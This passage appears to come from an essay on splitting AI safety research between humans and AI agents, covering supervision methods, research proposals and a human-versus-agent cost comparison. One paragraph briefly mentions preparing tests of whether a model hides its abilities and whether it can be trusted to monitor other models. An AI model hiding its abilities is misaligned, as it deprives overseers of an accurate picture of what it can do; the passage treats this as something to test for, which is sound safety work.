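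A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's essay thought that better supervision of AI would help more than expertise in one subject, since it would let people use stronger AI on every problem. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that, without more basic research, nobody can say how much risk a supervision method removes. The two kinds of work may depend on each other, but a researcher without a favourite problem should probably start with supervision.

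Human work on problems that are hard to hand over to AI also keeps its value. If AI does 10,000 units of research but only 100 on a particular question, 100 units of human work make up half of the research on that question. The same commenter gave as examples conceptual questions, policy, and theoretical problems that a few years of human work could turn into something AI can solve. Hobbhahn's earlier essay, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, adds physical security, company culture and getting managers to reserve computing for safety, all of which take time however fast AI works.

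The essay also recommends writing detailed research proposals now, so that AI can start on them immediately. The results from Chen and colleagues weaken the case for proposals that only suggest a method for improving a known score. Proposals are more likely to help if they identify a neglected danger, define what would count as progress and specify which results would show that the approach has failed. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got these judgements wrong.

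Hobbhahn expects AI to eventually make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants a lead of a few months or years, so that people can use each new AI system, as soon as it is ready, to make the next one safer. For instance, a team could prepare tests of whether a model is hiding its abilities and whether it can be trusted to monitor other models, then run them on the day the model is available.

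Human work is hardest to justify on new methods for faults that already have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, a person would have to be nearly 40 times as productive per hour to be worth the money.
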